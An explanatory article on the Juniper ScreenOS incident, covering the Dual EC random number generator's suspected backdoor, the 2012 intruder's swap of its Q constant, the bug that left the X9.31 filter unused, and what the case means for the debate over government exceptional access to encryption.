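# The Juniper ScreenOS incident and the argument that built-in backdoors get repurposed

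## Dual EC and Juniper's decision to use it, 2006 to 2013

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of networking equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, and that the code could let an attacker decrypt customers' traffic. Outside researchers soon worked out that an intruder had replaced one constant in Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Many cryptographers believed that Dual EC contained a backdoor, a way around a system's protection that is built in deliberately and can be used by whoever holds its secret. Opponents of government access to encrypted data have since cited the case as evidence that outsiders can take over a backdoor, and the same argument now appears in debates about hidden or remote access to AI chips and models.

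### What random numbers do for encryption

Encryption protects a message only while nobody else can guess the key, so a device setting up an encrypted link must first choose numbers that outsiders cannot predict. Its hardware can supply a little true randomness, but rarely enough, so a pseudorandom number generator stretches that small supply into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its internal state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. These steps are deterministic and the procedure is public, so anyone who learns the state can compute every number the device will produce, including keys, until it takes in fresh randomness. This is why the first requirement in *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) is that seeing some of the outputs must not help anyone predict the others.

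This is a practical worry because devices send some of their random numbers over the network unencrypted. NetScreen firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links, for example between two offices. Two VPN devices agree on their encryption keys through a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). During the exchange, each device sends the other a nonce, an unencrypted random value that makes the session unique, and draws a secret random number that goes into the key. ScreenOS took both the nonce and the secret number from the same generator. An eavesdropper who could work out the generator's state from the nonce could therefore compute the secret number and then the key, and decrypt recorded traffic without access to the firewall.

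### How Dual EC works

Dual EC (short for Dual_EC_DRBG) relies on elliptic curves. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a large but finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the multiple sP. A computer can find sP from s and P almost instantly. Finding s from P and sP is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical method for solving it on curves of the size cryptographers use.

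The generator has two public points, P and Q, and a secret state s, which is a 256-bit number in the version Juniper used. One round goes as follows, where x(...) is the first coordinate of a point.

1. The device turns its old state s0 into s1 = x(s0P).
2. It computes r1 = x(s1Q), drops the top 16 bits and hands out the remaining 30 bytes as random output.
3. It computes the next state, s2 = x(s1P).

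The generator computes both the output and the next state from s1, using Q for the output and P for the next state. Every point on this curve except the zero point is a multiple of every other, so there is always some number d for which P = dQ. Computing both values from s1 would be harmless if nobody knew d.

In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave a short talk at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara about what a person could do with d, the number for which dQ = P. *On the Possibility of a Back Door* describes an attack that starts with one block of output. The attacker tries all 65,536 values of the 16 bits missing from the block, about half of which correspond to points on the curve. The right guess gives the point s1Q. Multiplying it by d gives d·s1Q = s1·dQ = s1P, and the first coordinate of s1P is the next state, so the attacker doesn't need to know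 s1. A couple of bytes from the following block are enough to rule out the wrong guesses. In every experiment Shumow and Ferguson ran, 32 bytes of output identified the state uniquely.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with ordinary numbers in place of curve points. Multiplying a point then becomes raising a number to a power, and every result is the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so that P = 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. Suppose the state is 4. The output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4 (the same as the state by coincidence), and the next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. An observer who sees only the output, 4, but knows d can calculate 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, the next state. The observer can then predict the device's next output, 5¹⁸, which leaves 6. Anyone could find d in this example by trying a few values, but that search is infeasible with 256-bit numbers.

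Whoever chooses the constants can easily create such a d. Shumow and Ferguson had no way of knowing NSA's secret, so they made their own d for the experiment. They picked a random number, multiplied P by it to get a new Q, and then calculated d by a routine inversion. The resulting Q looks like any other point. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NIST, the US standards institute, of planting a backdoor, and said they did not know whether the algorithm's designer had d.

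Some defenders of Dual EC doubted that the attack would work in practice. Richard George, a former technical director of NSA's defensive arm, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover the state, and that none had done so. Bernstein and colleagues, with a larger group, had posted such a demonstration the month before. They substituted their own constants in several software libraries that secure web connections. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack took at most about two and a half seconds against one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library, and about an hour against another that exposed less of the output. The attack therefore takes much longer when an eavesdropper sees less raw output, and it becomes impractical with less than about 26 bytes of a block.

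### A lock with a private key

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Dual EC works in a similar way. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a paper by researchers who later analyzed ScreenOS, describes Q as the public key and d as the private one. Each block of output is in effect the device's next state, encrypted under Q. Someone who understands this weakness but lacks d cannot exploit it, whereas an ordinary software flaw can be exploited by anyone who finds it. NSA uses the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", for weaknesses that it expects only it can exploit.

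The openly debated version of the idea is called exceptional access, a built-in means for authorities to read encrypted data. It usually relies on key escrow, in which the authorities or someone acting for them keep a key that decrypts the traffic. The first prominent example was the Clipper chip, which NSA introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted each conversation and also encrypted the conversation's key under a second key known to the US government, so that officials with a warrant could recover the conversation's key and listen. Civil libertarians, technology companies and senators from both parties fought the plan, and RSA distributed posters that read "Sink Clipper!". By 1996 the White House had backed down.

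Dual EC can fairly be called a form of key escrow. In January 2005 Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application that described using the algorithm this way, with an "escrow administrator" holding the secret number d. They also described how to prevent it, by deriving Q from a hash (a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards) of arbitrary text, so that nobody could have chosen d first. The big difference from Clipper was that the government had told the public that Clipper contained a way in.

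### Standardisation and withdrawal

Dual EC came out of an effort to write new standards for random number generation. A banking standards committee began the work around 1998, and NIST and NSA staff came to dominate it. The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey said in a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that P and Q came from the algorithm's designers at NSA. In October 2004 he had emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could be generated another way, but that NSA had vetoed this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the significance at the time. Johnson's reply, which NIST has since made public, is probably the most telling document in this history, because the attack requires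 exactly that private key.

Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and papers by Kristian Gjøsteen in March 2006 and by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in May 2006 found that its output was measurably biased. Discarding many more bits from each block would have reduced the bias and also closed the backdoor. NIST published the standard that June, with Dual EC unchanged as one of four approved generators. An appendix let users make their own P and Q, but products seeking federal certification had to use NSA's. In March 2007 NIST added an extra state update to the algorithm. NIST's stated reason was to protect past outputs if someone stole the state. The original version had let a device mix in fresh data at a point that often defeated the attack. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the revision made the attack work again, although an attacker would still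 have to guess the fresh data.

George has offered an innocent explanation, which is that NSA wanted certification for its own equipment that used the algorithm and assumed nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly. That would explain why NSA's points appear in the standard. It is harder to reconcile with the rule that kept everyone else from certifying different points, or with the instruction to Johnson.

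The suspicion was public after the Microsoft talk. Schneier wrote in his widely read November 2007 essay, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, that the weakness could "only be described as a backdoor". NIST replied to him by letter that it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

By then RSA had already made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, which many other companies built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA received $10 million in a deal that set this default. The figure comes from two unnamed people familiar with the contract, but RSA itself confirmed that Dual EC was the default. In a response quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA categorically denied entering a secret contract to put a *known flawed* generator into its libraries,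 and said it had chosen the default in 2004, when NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. These statements could all be true even if RSA took the money, and several former employees told Reuters that government officials had misled RSA about what it was getting.

The argument over NSA's intentions changed in September 2013, when newspapers published material from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Ball, Borger and colleagues reported in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in a 2006 standard. They did not name Dual EC, but they almost certainly meant it, because they identified the flaw as one that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. The story quotes only fragments of the memos, in which NSA called its campaign to get the standard adopted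 internationally "a challenge in finesse" and noted that it eventually became "the sole editor". The claim that NSA engineered the flaw is the reporters' reading of documents they saw but did not print in full. Together with Johnson's email and the certification rule, it makes a strong case that NSA built the weakness on purpose. However, NSA's d has never become public, and there is no public record of the agency using it against anyone.

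NIST (2013) responded within days with a bulletin strongly recommending that Dual EC "no longer be used". NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and published the final revision without it in June 2015. Kelsey (2015) said in a talk that the algorithm should not have gone into the standard in that form. Kelsey also said that people had raised both the bias and the possible backdoor while the committee was still at work, and that NIST had relied on NSA for the elliptic curve expertise it lacked.

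### Why Juniper added it

Juniper had bought NetScreen, which made the firewalls, in 2004 for $4 billion. It added Dual EC in ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008, more than a year after the Microsoft talk and eleven months after Schneier's essay. There was no obvious technical need for Dual EC, because earlier releases already had a working generator, an older design known as X9.31, which took its starting values from randomness that the device collected.

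In 2016 Juniper told the security researcher Andy Isaacson that it had installed Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", according to a message seen by Menn (2020) and reported in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products*. Juniper has never said which customer. Isaacson and others infer that it was a US government agency, because no other government is known to have insisted on Dual EC. In July 2020, nearly five years after the breach became public, the company told members of Congress that it had never investigated why it had added the algorithm.

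Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear* (2021) gave a fuller account a year later. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, all unnamed, said that the Department of Defense, NSA's parent agency and a major Juniper customer, had insisted on Dual EC even though better-trusted alternatives existed. The employees said that the department tied some future contracts to Dual EC. They also said that Juniper knew about the suspected backdoor and some engineers were worried, but the company went ahead because NIST had approved the algorithm and the department was a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

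The four sources had taken part in the decision or been briefed on it, and their account fits the "customer requirement" of 2016. But Bloomberg cited no contract or other document for this part of its report. It also dated NIST's approval to 2008, two years too late, so it was wrong to describe Juniper as reacting to a brand-new standard. A request from the Pentagon would not by itself prove an intention to spy. OpenSSL, the widely used open-source encryption project, also included Dual EC because a sponsor wanted everything in the NIST standard, and its project manager later wrote that he had not expected anyone to be "stupid enough" to use it in practice.

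The Pentagon story also doesn't explain the oddest feature of Juniper's version, which is that ScreenOS used the standard P with Juniper's own Q. Federal certification called for NSA's Q, and the secret number that goes with NSA's Q is useless against a different one. Engineers who had read about the attack may have changed Q as a precaution, but the change could also have given a new secret to whoever generated the new Q. Juniper has not described how it made its Q, and nobody can tell from Q alone.

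In October 2013, after the Snowden stories, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, wrote to companies whose products contained Dual EC. Juniper replied that only ScreenOS used the algorithm, and that the way it did so "should not be vulnerable" to the suspected weakness. Juniper said this was because ScreenOS used "self-generated basis points" instead of the ones NIST recommended, and because it fed the output of Dual EC into X9.31, which produced the numbers ScreenOS used for encryption. Juniper published the same text on its support site. In November, CERT/CC included the statement in *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013), which listed Juniper as "Not Affected".

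Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues explain in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that the two safeguards differed greatly in strength. Using Juniper's own Q protected customers only if nobody knew the matching d, and they had only Juniper's word for that. Juniper could have offered evidence by deriving Q from a published text, a method described in Certicom's patent application. Filtering the output through X9.31 was much better protection, because even an eavesdropper who knew d could not begin the attack without seeing a raw block of Dual EC output. Juniper's assurance therefore depended almost entirely on the filter. By the time Juniper gave that assurance, an intruder had already replaced the company's Q, and in the default configuration the filter never ran.

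## The replaced constant: the 2012 break-in and the forensic findings of 2015 to 2018

Bloomberg gives the fullest account of the break-in, based on interviews with two people involved in Juniper's later investigation and an internal document setting out the findings. In 2012 Juniper discovered that hackers had stolen a file containing the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. The company did not realise that the hackers returned soon afterwards, got into a server where Juniper prepared new versions of ScreenOS for customers, and altered the code. Customers then received the intruder's Q in Juniper's official releases, starting with 6.3.0r12 in August 2012 and 6.2.0r15 that September.

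Juniper detected another intrusion in 2014. Its investigators thought the two incidents were unrelated thefts of trade secrets, and the company played both down when it reported them to the FBI and the Department of Defense. Juniper kept shipping the altered code until December 2015.

### The disclosure and the search for the change

On 17 December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer told customers that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS (Worrall, 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*). The code introduced two separate flaws, one that could let "a knowledgeable attacker" take administrative control of a NetScreen device and another that could let such an attacker decrypt VPN connections. Juniper issued patches for both.

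Worrall added that the company had received no reports of anyone exploiting them. This was weak evidence about the decryption flaw, since an eavesdropper only has to copy passing traffic, which leaves no trace on the firewall. Juniper Networks (2015) conceded in its technical bulletin that customers could not detect such decryption and had no workaround for it. The patch protected only future traffic, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, warned that it was possible to decrypt recordings of old traffic.

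Juniper did not explain how the decryption worked, so outside researchers compared the patched software with the versions it replaced. They did much of this on Twitter, and ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post from 19 December, summarizes it. The text strings in the two versions were almost identical except for one long number, which began 9585320E in an altered release and 2C55E5E4 in its patched version. The number came directly after five published constants of P-256, the elliptic curve that ScreenOS used for Dual EC. One early guess was that the intruder had inserted a bad coordinate to move the calculations onto a weaker curve, but that curve would not have been weak enough for live eavesdropping.

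Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, of the security firm Comsecuris, then found that the software treated the number as the first coordinate of a point and calculated the second itself. He also noticed an error message, "EC PRNG KAT failure", which suggested an elliptic-curve random number generator. Juniper's 2013 support page had said that ScreenOS used Dual EC with its own points. From these clues, outsiders had a good idea of what the intruder had done within two days of the announcement.

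The only other change they found was in the known-answer test (KAT), a self-test in which the device runs the generator on fixed inputs and compares the result with a stored answer. A new Q produces a different result, so the intruder had replaced the stored answer as well. The intruder had changed only parameters in Juniper's program. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who followed the work, wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *on juniper backdoor* (2015) that the creepiest thing about the flaw was that there didn't seem to be any unauthorised code.

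### What the new Q did

The earlier example with remainders after division by 23 shows why a new constant was enough. In that example, P was 10, Q was 5 and the secret was 3. If an intruder leaves P alone and changes Q to 19, the matching secret becomes 9, because 19⁹ leaves a remainder of 10, which is P.

The device starts again from state 4. It calculates 19⁴ = 130,321, which leaves a remainder of 3, and outputs the 3. Its next state is 10⁴, which leaves 18 as before, since the next state depends only on P. The intruder sees the 3 and calculates 3⁹ = 19,683, which leaves 18, the correct state. Anyone still using the old secret calculates 3³ = 27, which leaves 4, the wrong state.

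So the same edit let the intruder in and locked out anyone who held the secret for Juniper's Q. This is key substitution, which means taking over a built-in access mechanism by replacing its public key. The intruder did not need to steal the original secret, d, or even know whether anyone held it.

No outsider can prove that the intruder knew a d for the new Q, but Checkoway and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the intruder generated that Q maliciously. One reader of Green's post suggested that an insider might have swapped in a safe Q to close a backdoor. This is logically possible but hard to reconcile with a break-in that began with stolen source code.

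### Why the filter never ran

A new Q should still have been useless, because X9.31 was there to process everything that Dual EC produced. Checkoway and colleagues traced the failure by decompiling ScreenOS, that is, turning the released machine code back into something a programmer can read. They published their analysis in 2016 and a revised version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, in 2018. When some part of ScreenOS 6.2 or 6.3 asks for random numbers, the software goes through these steps:

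1. The main routine sets a counter to 0.
2. It calls a reseeding routine, which gets 32 bytes from Dual EC and stores them in a buffer, a reserved area of memory.
3. The reseeding routine copies the first 8 bytes to X9.31 as a new seed and the other 24 as a new key. It then sets the counter to 32.
4. Back in the main routine, a loop should overwrite the buffer with output from X9.31, 8 bytes at a time, for as long as the counter is below 32.

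The two routines share one counter. It is already at 32 when the loop begins, so the loop never runs and X9.31 produces nothing. The routines also share the buffer, which still holds the 32 bytes from Dual EC, and the rest of ScreenOS uses those bytes as the final output. The shared buffer would have been safe without the counter mistake, because X9.31 would have overwritten its contents.

The reseeding step ran on every request by default, but an undocumented command could turn it off. Turning it off created a different weakness, because the first output after a reseed was the same as the seed and key that X9.31 would use from then on. An eavesdropper who captured that output and could guess the device's clock value could predict later outputs without knowing d.

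Several experienced researchers examined this routine knowing that it probably contained a bug, but missed it until another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, pointed out the counter on 21 December. The mistake is easy to miss because in most well-written code a loop counter belongs to the routine that uses it, so a reader has no reason to check whether another routine has changed it.

### Five changes in one release

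There is no evidence that the intruder wrote this bug. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* draws on dozens of ScreenOS releases spanning nearly a decade, and the bug first appears in version 6.2, in October 2008, together with Dual EC. As far as anyone outside Juniper knows, the company's own engineers made all of the changes in that release, five of which matter here.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
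|---|---|---|
| Random number generator | X9.31, seeded from randomness the device collects | Dual EC, with X9.31 as a filter |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 calls | Every call |
| Loop counter | Private to the main routine | Shared with the reseeding routine, so X9.31 never runs |
| Length of IKE nonces | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Nonces generated in advance | No | Yes |

The attack needs the first four changes, and the fifth makes it much more useful. Nonce length has the largest effect. A 32-byte nonce contains 30 bytes from one Dual EC block and 2 bytes from the next, so the attacker has only 2¹⁶ candidates to try and usually ends up with one to three. With a 20-byte nonce, 12 bytes would be missing, leaving 2⁹⁶ candidates (about 8 × 10²⁸), which is too many for anyone to search.

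Most devices on the internet use 20-byte nonces, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from longer ones. The closest they found to a rationale concerned a different protocol, for which the Department of Defense had apparently argued that these public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level.

Dual EC required a lot of custom code, and certification doesn't explain why Juniper added it, since ScreenOS already had federal approval for X9.31 and Juniper never sought approval for Dual EC. The researchers thought the constant reseeding and the shared counter could be bugs, though they called the counter "a very strange one". Generating nonces in advance has an ordinary explanation. The researchers found that Dual EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, so adding it had probably slowed down VPN connections, and having nonces ready would have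 hidden the delay.

One release introduced everything the attack required, which is suspicious. But the firmware shows only what the engineers changed, not why, and each of the stranger choices could be a mistake or a customer's request. Juniper's internal emails and bug reports might explain the changes, but the company has not released them.

### Decrypting a connection

IKE uses a method called Diffie-Hellman to work the two devices' secret numbers into the key. Each device computes a public value from its secret number and sends it to the other. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees the public values therefore needs only one of the two secret numbers to calculate the shared secret.

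The attack on Dual EC recovers the generator's state after a nonce and can predict only later outputs, so it reveals a device's secret number only if the device generated that number after the nonce. ScreenOS appears at first to generate them in the safe order, since its IKE code writes the Diffie-Hellman value into the message before the nonce.

The fifth change undid this protection. ScreenOS 6.2 keeps queues of pre-generated nonces and secret numbers, and it fills the nonce queue first. In a simple setup, the generator's first four outputs become nonces and the next two become secret numbers. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so an attacker can work out the secret number from the nonce. ScreenOS refills the queues one entry per second, again starting with nonces, which normally preserves this order. A burst of connections can empty the queues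 and reverse the order, and an attacker would then need a nonce from an earlier connection.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* also describes a test of the whole attack. The researchers bought a NetScreen firewall, a Secure Services Gateway 550M. They didn't know the d for the intruder's Q, so they generated their own pair and put their Q into release 6.3.0r12, along with a matching known-answer test and checksum. The device accepted the altered software without a valid digital signature because it had no certificate installed to check it against.

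They then set up three VPN configurations, connected to each from a computer running the open-source program strongSwan, and recorded the traffic. Two used the original version of IKE, IKEv1, one with a preshared key (in effect a password that both sides know) and the other with a digital certificate. The third used the newer IKEv2 with a preshared key. The researchers decrypted each connection using only its own packets. This shows that a person who chose Q could read the traffic, but it is not evidence that the intruder did.

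Some customers' VPN configurations would have protected them. IKEv1 uses the preshared key to calculate the encryption keys, so the attacker needs it too. In the experiment the researchers already knew it. A real attacker would have to guess it by trying likely passwords against the recorded traffic, which fails against a strong key. But many keys are weak, and one commercial VPN service told its customers to enter "vpnserver". IKEv1 also has a rarely discussed mode in which the two sides encrypt their nonces, which stops the attack completely. The newer IKEv2 offers neither protection because its encryption keys do not depend on how the two sides prove their identity, so its users were more exposed than careful users of IKEv1.

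### Why testing did not catch it

Someone without d cannot distinguish Dual EC's output under the intruder's Q from its output under Juniper's. Customers therefore could not have detected the switch by examining their traffic, nor could Juniper have detected it by testing the numbers its devices produced. The known-answer test did not reveal it either, because that test only checks that the device does the arithmetic correctly, and the intruder had updated the expected answer to match the new Q.

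Checkoway and colleagues looked for ways to recognise affected devices from outside. They tested whether Dual EC's known bias would help by comparing 2 million blocks generated with Dual EC to 2 million random blocks. The quantity they measured averaged 65,536.78 in one set and 65,536.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 256 in both. An observer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to tell the two apart. A small programming error in ScreenOS was more revealing, because it kept the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce from ever being zero. But both methods only help to show that a device uses Dual EC, and neither can distinguish one Q from another.

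Certification should have caught the older problem, that the X9.31 filter never ran. Under the US government's FIPS standards, accredited laboratories examine security products before federal agencies buy them. ScreenOS passed with X9.31 as its approved generator, and the laboratory did not notice that X9.31 never produced any output. A test that recorded which parts of the program ran might have exposed this. The researchers acknowledge that Juniper had, on paper, followed good practice by using a NIST-approved algorithm, checking it against known answers and putting a second generator behind it.

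### The hard-coded password

The second flaw Juniper disclosed was much cruder. Someone had added a fixed password to the ScreenOS code that checks logins over SSH and Telnet, two protocols for controlling a device remotely. The password worked with any username and gave full administrative control. HD Moore of the security company Rapid7 described the password in *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) and thought the intruder had chosen it to look like one of the many debugging messages in the code.

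The Dutch security firm Fox-IT said it found the password within six hours of starting work, and a quick search turned up about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet. Once the password was public, anyone could use it. Publishing the intruder's Q created no such danger, because an attacker also needs d. A login with the password leaves entries in the device's log, although an intruder with administrative control could delete them. In October 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the password flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to the updated database entry in GCVE's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015). That listing does not cover the decryption flaw.

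The sources disagree about when the password was added. Juniper confirmed it was present in releases 6.3.0r17 to 6.3.0r20, and *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* dates the first of these to April 2013. Moore guessed late 2013. Bloomberg reports that the hackers came back and added it in 2014, which cannot be right if customers already had it in April 2013. The discrepancy matters mainly because Bloomberg's account attributes both changes to one group. Juniper called the two flaws independent in its bulletin, and when they became public, some observers thought different groups might be responsible.

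### Who did it

Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper had hired Mandiant, the investigations division of the security company FireEye, and people familiar with the inquiry said it had concluded that APT 5 was responsible. Juniper itself has blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", in its July 2020 letter to members of Congress. Mandiant declined to comment.

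Bloomberg's attribution of the breach to China is better sourced than its account of why Juniper adopted Dual EC, because the reporters saw an internal document as well as speaking to people involved. The attribution is probably right, but outsiders cannot check it, because the document is not public and neither Juniper nor Mandiant has published the technical evidence. FireEye told Bloomberg that APT 5 had long tried to find or introduce weaknesses in encryption products. That fits the case, but a FireEye division investigated the breach, so the statement adds little independent support. China's foreign ministry said that it opposed "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence and accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft.

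### The patches

Juniper's first patch removed the password and put the company's old Q back. It left Dual EC in place, and the generator's output still reached the network unfiltered. If someone knew the d for Juniper's Q, the patch restored the access that the intruder had cut off in 2012.

Juniper had reason to know this was not enough. According to its bulletin, the unauthorised change allowed decryption, but changing Q could not have allowed this if X9.31 had been filtering the output as the company had claimed in 2013. In January 2016, after press coverage of the researchers' findings, Juniper announced that it would remove Dual EC from ScreenOS in the first half of that year.

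## The case in the dispute over government access to encrypted data, 2015 to 2026

Juniper's disclosure came during a debate about exceptional access. Since 2014, US law enforcement officials had been warning that they were "going dark" because they could intercept end-to-end encrypted messages but not read them, since only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. The officials wanted technology companies to redesign their products so that investigators with a court order could again read messages. Computer scientists answered that outsiders might exploit any mechanism built for this purpose. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* used the Juniper case to make that answer more specific.

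### Swapping the key instead of stealing it

The argument has five steps.

1. An exceptional access system is secure only if nobody but the authorities can use it. Most of the debate had therefore been about how to guard the secret key.
2. ScreenOS was in effect such a system, with Q as the public key and d as the secret one. The intruder took it over without needing Juniper's d.
3. Changing a constant was enough, because the rest of the mechanism was already in place. An attacker who wants to add such a mechanism to a program that lacks one must generally make "extremely invasive changes", which are easier to detect.
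4. The new output looked just as random as the old, so neither customers nor Juniper's own tests could reveal the switch.
5. Anyone who proposes an exceptional access system should therefore have to show that nobody can take it over in this way.

The researchers' conclusion is about the burden of proof. They do not claim that safe exceptional access is impossible, which a single case could not establish. But the case shows that guarding the secret key isn't enough. Splitting a secret key between two agencies, as the Clipper plan did, makes theft harder but does not stop an intruder from changing the matching public key inside the product. The third step is the easiest to dispute, since it depends on how much work Dual EC saved the intruder.

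### Juniper's answer to Congress

In June 2020 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, two other senators and 13 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Juniper to ask how Dual EC had got into its products and what its investigation had found. At the time, Attorney General William Barr was pressing technology companies to weaken their encryption. *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, an announcement from Wyden's office, quotes the members as saying that Juniper's experiences could provide "a valuable case study about the dangers of backdoors".

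Juniper's general counsel, Brian Martin, replied on 17 July that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by the use of Dual EC (Juniper Networks, 2020). He wrote that the attacker had bypassed the measures that protected the source code's integrity, and he opposed any law that would mandate backdoors.

Matthew Green, one of the researchers who had analyzed ScreenOS, responded in CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. He said that Juniper's statement was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into the company. But he said it obscured the broader point that they had apparently modified the algorithm once inside to spy on customers. Green is right, and how the intruders got in does not affect the argument, because an intruder substitutes the key after getting access to the code.

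Juniper may have conceded as much in private. Menn reported for Reuters in October 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress in July that an unnamed national government had "converted" the mechanism first created by NSA. The published letter does not say this or mention NSA. Menn may have seen a different document, because Juniper evidently gave Congress answers that month or later that are not in the letter. According to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015*, the company repeated that a customer had asked for Dual EC and added that nobody involved in the decision still worked there. "Converted" may also be Menn's paraphrase, since the story does not quote Juniper directly on this point.

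### An intruder who controls the code

Anyone who can rewrite a firewall's source code can add a backdoor, whether or not the product already has one. The hard-coded password, for example, was a small edit that had nothing to do with Dual EC. It went unnoticed for more than two and a half years, nearly as long as the new Q, so the history gives no reason to think Juniper would have caught a cruder backdoor much sooner.

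To use the password, the intruder had to log in to a firewall, which risked leaving a trace, and anyone else who found the password could do the same. The new Q let the intruder, and nobody else, decrypt traffic without leaving a trace.

To get all this from ScreenOS 6.1, an intruder would have had to add Dual EC and lengthen the nonces, not just change a constant. A reviewer might well have questioned those larger changes.

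However, the intruder could have enabled passive decryption by altering a few lines of ScreenOS 6.1 to fix the key of its X9.31 generator at a chosen value. The output would still have looked random, but the intruder could have predicted it. Anyone who studied the released software could also have found the key and decrypted the same traffic. The phrase "extremely invasive changes" is therefore fair for a backdoor with a private key, like Dual EC's, but too strong for passive decryption in general. Dual EC's main advantage to the intruder was exclusive access, obtained by changing numbers that most reviewers would have had no reason to question.

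### Whether anyone held the original secret

It is unproven that ScreenOS contained a working US government backdoor, though the case is often described as a foreign government turning one against Americans. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* acknowledges that nobody has shown that anyone knew the secret d for Juniper's Q. If Juniper generated Q in a way that left nobody with d, ScreenOS had no working backdoor from 2008 to 2012, and the intruder completed one rather than taking over an existing one.

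The technical argument holds even if nobody had the old secret, because an attacker can substitute a new key either way. The political lesson would be weaker, though, because a company making a bad engineering decision by leaving a place for a key nobody held is different from an agency losing control of its own spying tool.

There is one small clue that perhaps nobody held Juniper's d. Anyone using it to read ScreenOS traffic would have found, from late 2012, that it no longer worked on updated firewalls. Juniper shipped the altered code for three more years, and there is no public sign that anyone warned it. But a spy agency might have kept quiet to protect its secret, or watched too few of these firewalls to notice.

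In early 2021, members of Congress sent NSA seven questions about the Juniper incident. They had a new reason to ask, because suspected Russian spies had just broken into several federal agencies through software updates from SolarWinds, another government supplier. The questions, published by the office of Representative Stephen F. Lynch, included whether NSA had known that Dual EC contained a backdoor when it submitted the algorithm to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use the algorithm or to use points different from the published ones. The members also asked about a NIST cryptographer's account that NSA said in 2005 it had chosen the standard's point Q in a "secure, classified way". According to SecurityWeek, unclassified answers were due by 26 February. NSA does not appear to have published any.

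The members also wanted a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff at a 2018 briefing. Wyden's spokesman, Keith Chu, told Reuters and CyberScoop that NSA now said it could not find the report. Chu is the only named source for this, and NSA declined to comment to Reuters. If his account is accurate, the agency has either lost the report or does not want to hand it over.

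NSA seems to have changed its procedures. Three former senior intelligence officials told Menn that before the agency seeks a backdoor, it must now weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some kind of warning if adversaries discover and manipulate the backdoor. That suggests officials took the danger of a takeover seriously. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rules would work because NSA, according to Wyden's aides, has refused to give even the gist of them. A former senior NSA official told Menn that the agencies were still seeking special access because they considered it too valuable to give up.

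### Access schemes that governments disclose

Dual EC's designers never told users that it might contain a backdoor. Defenders of exceptional access can reply that a government could instead propose a scheme openly and let experts examine it. The best-known attempt is *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018). Ian Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was head of cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA. They complained that the debate lacked detail and offered six principles, including transparency. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, later confirmed in *Written testimony of Chloe Squires* that the government was using these principles.

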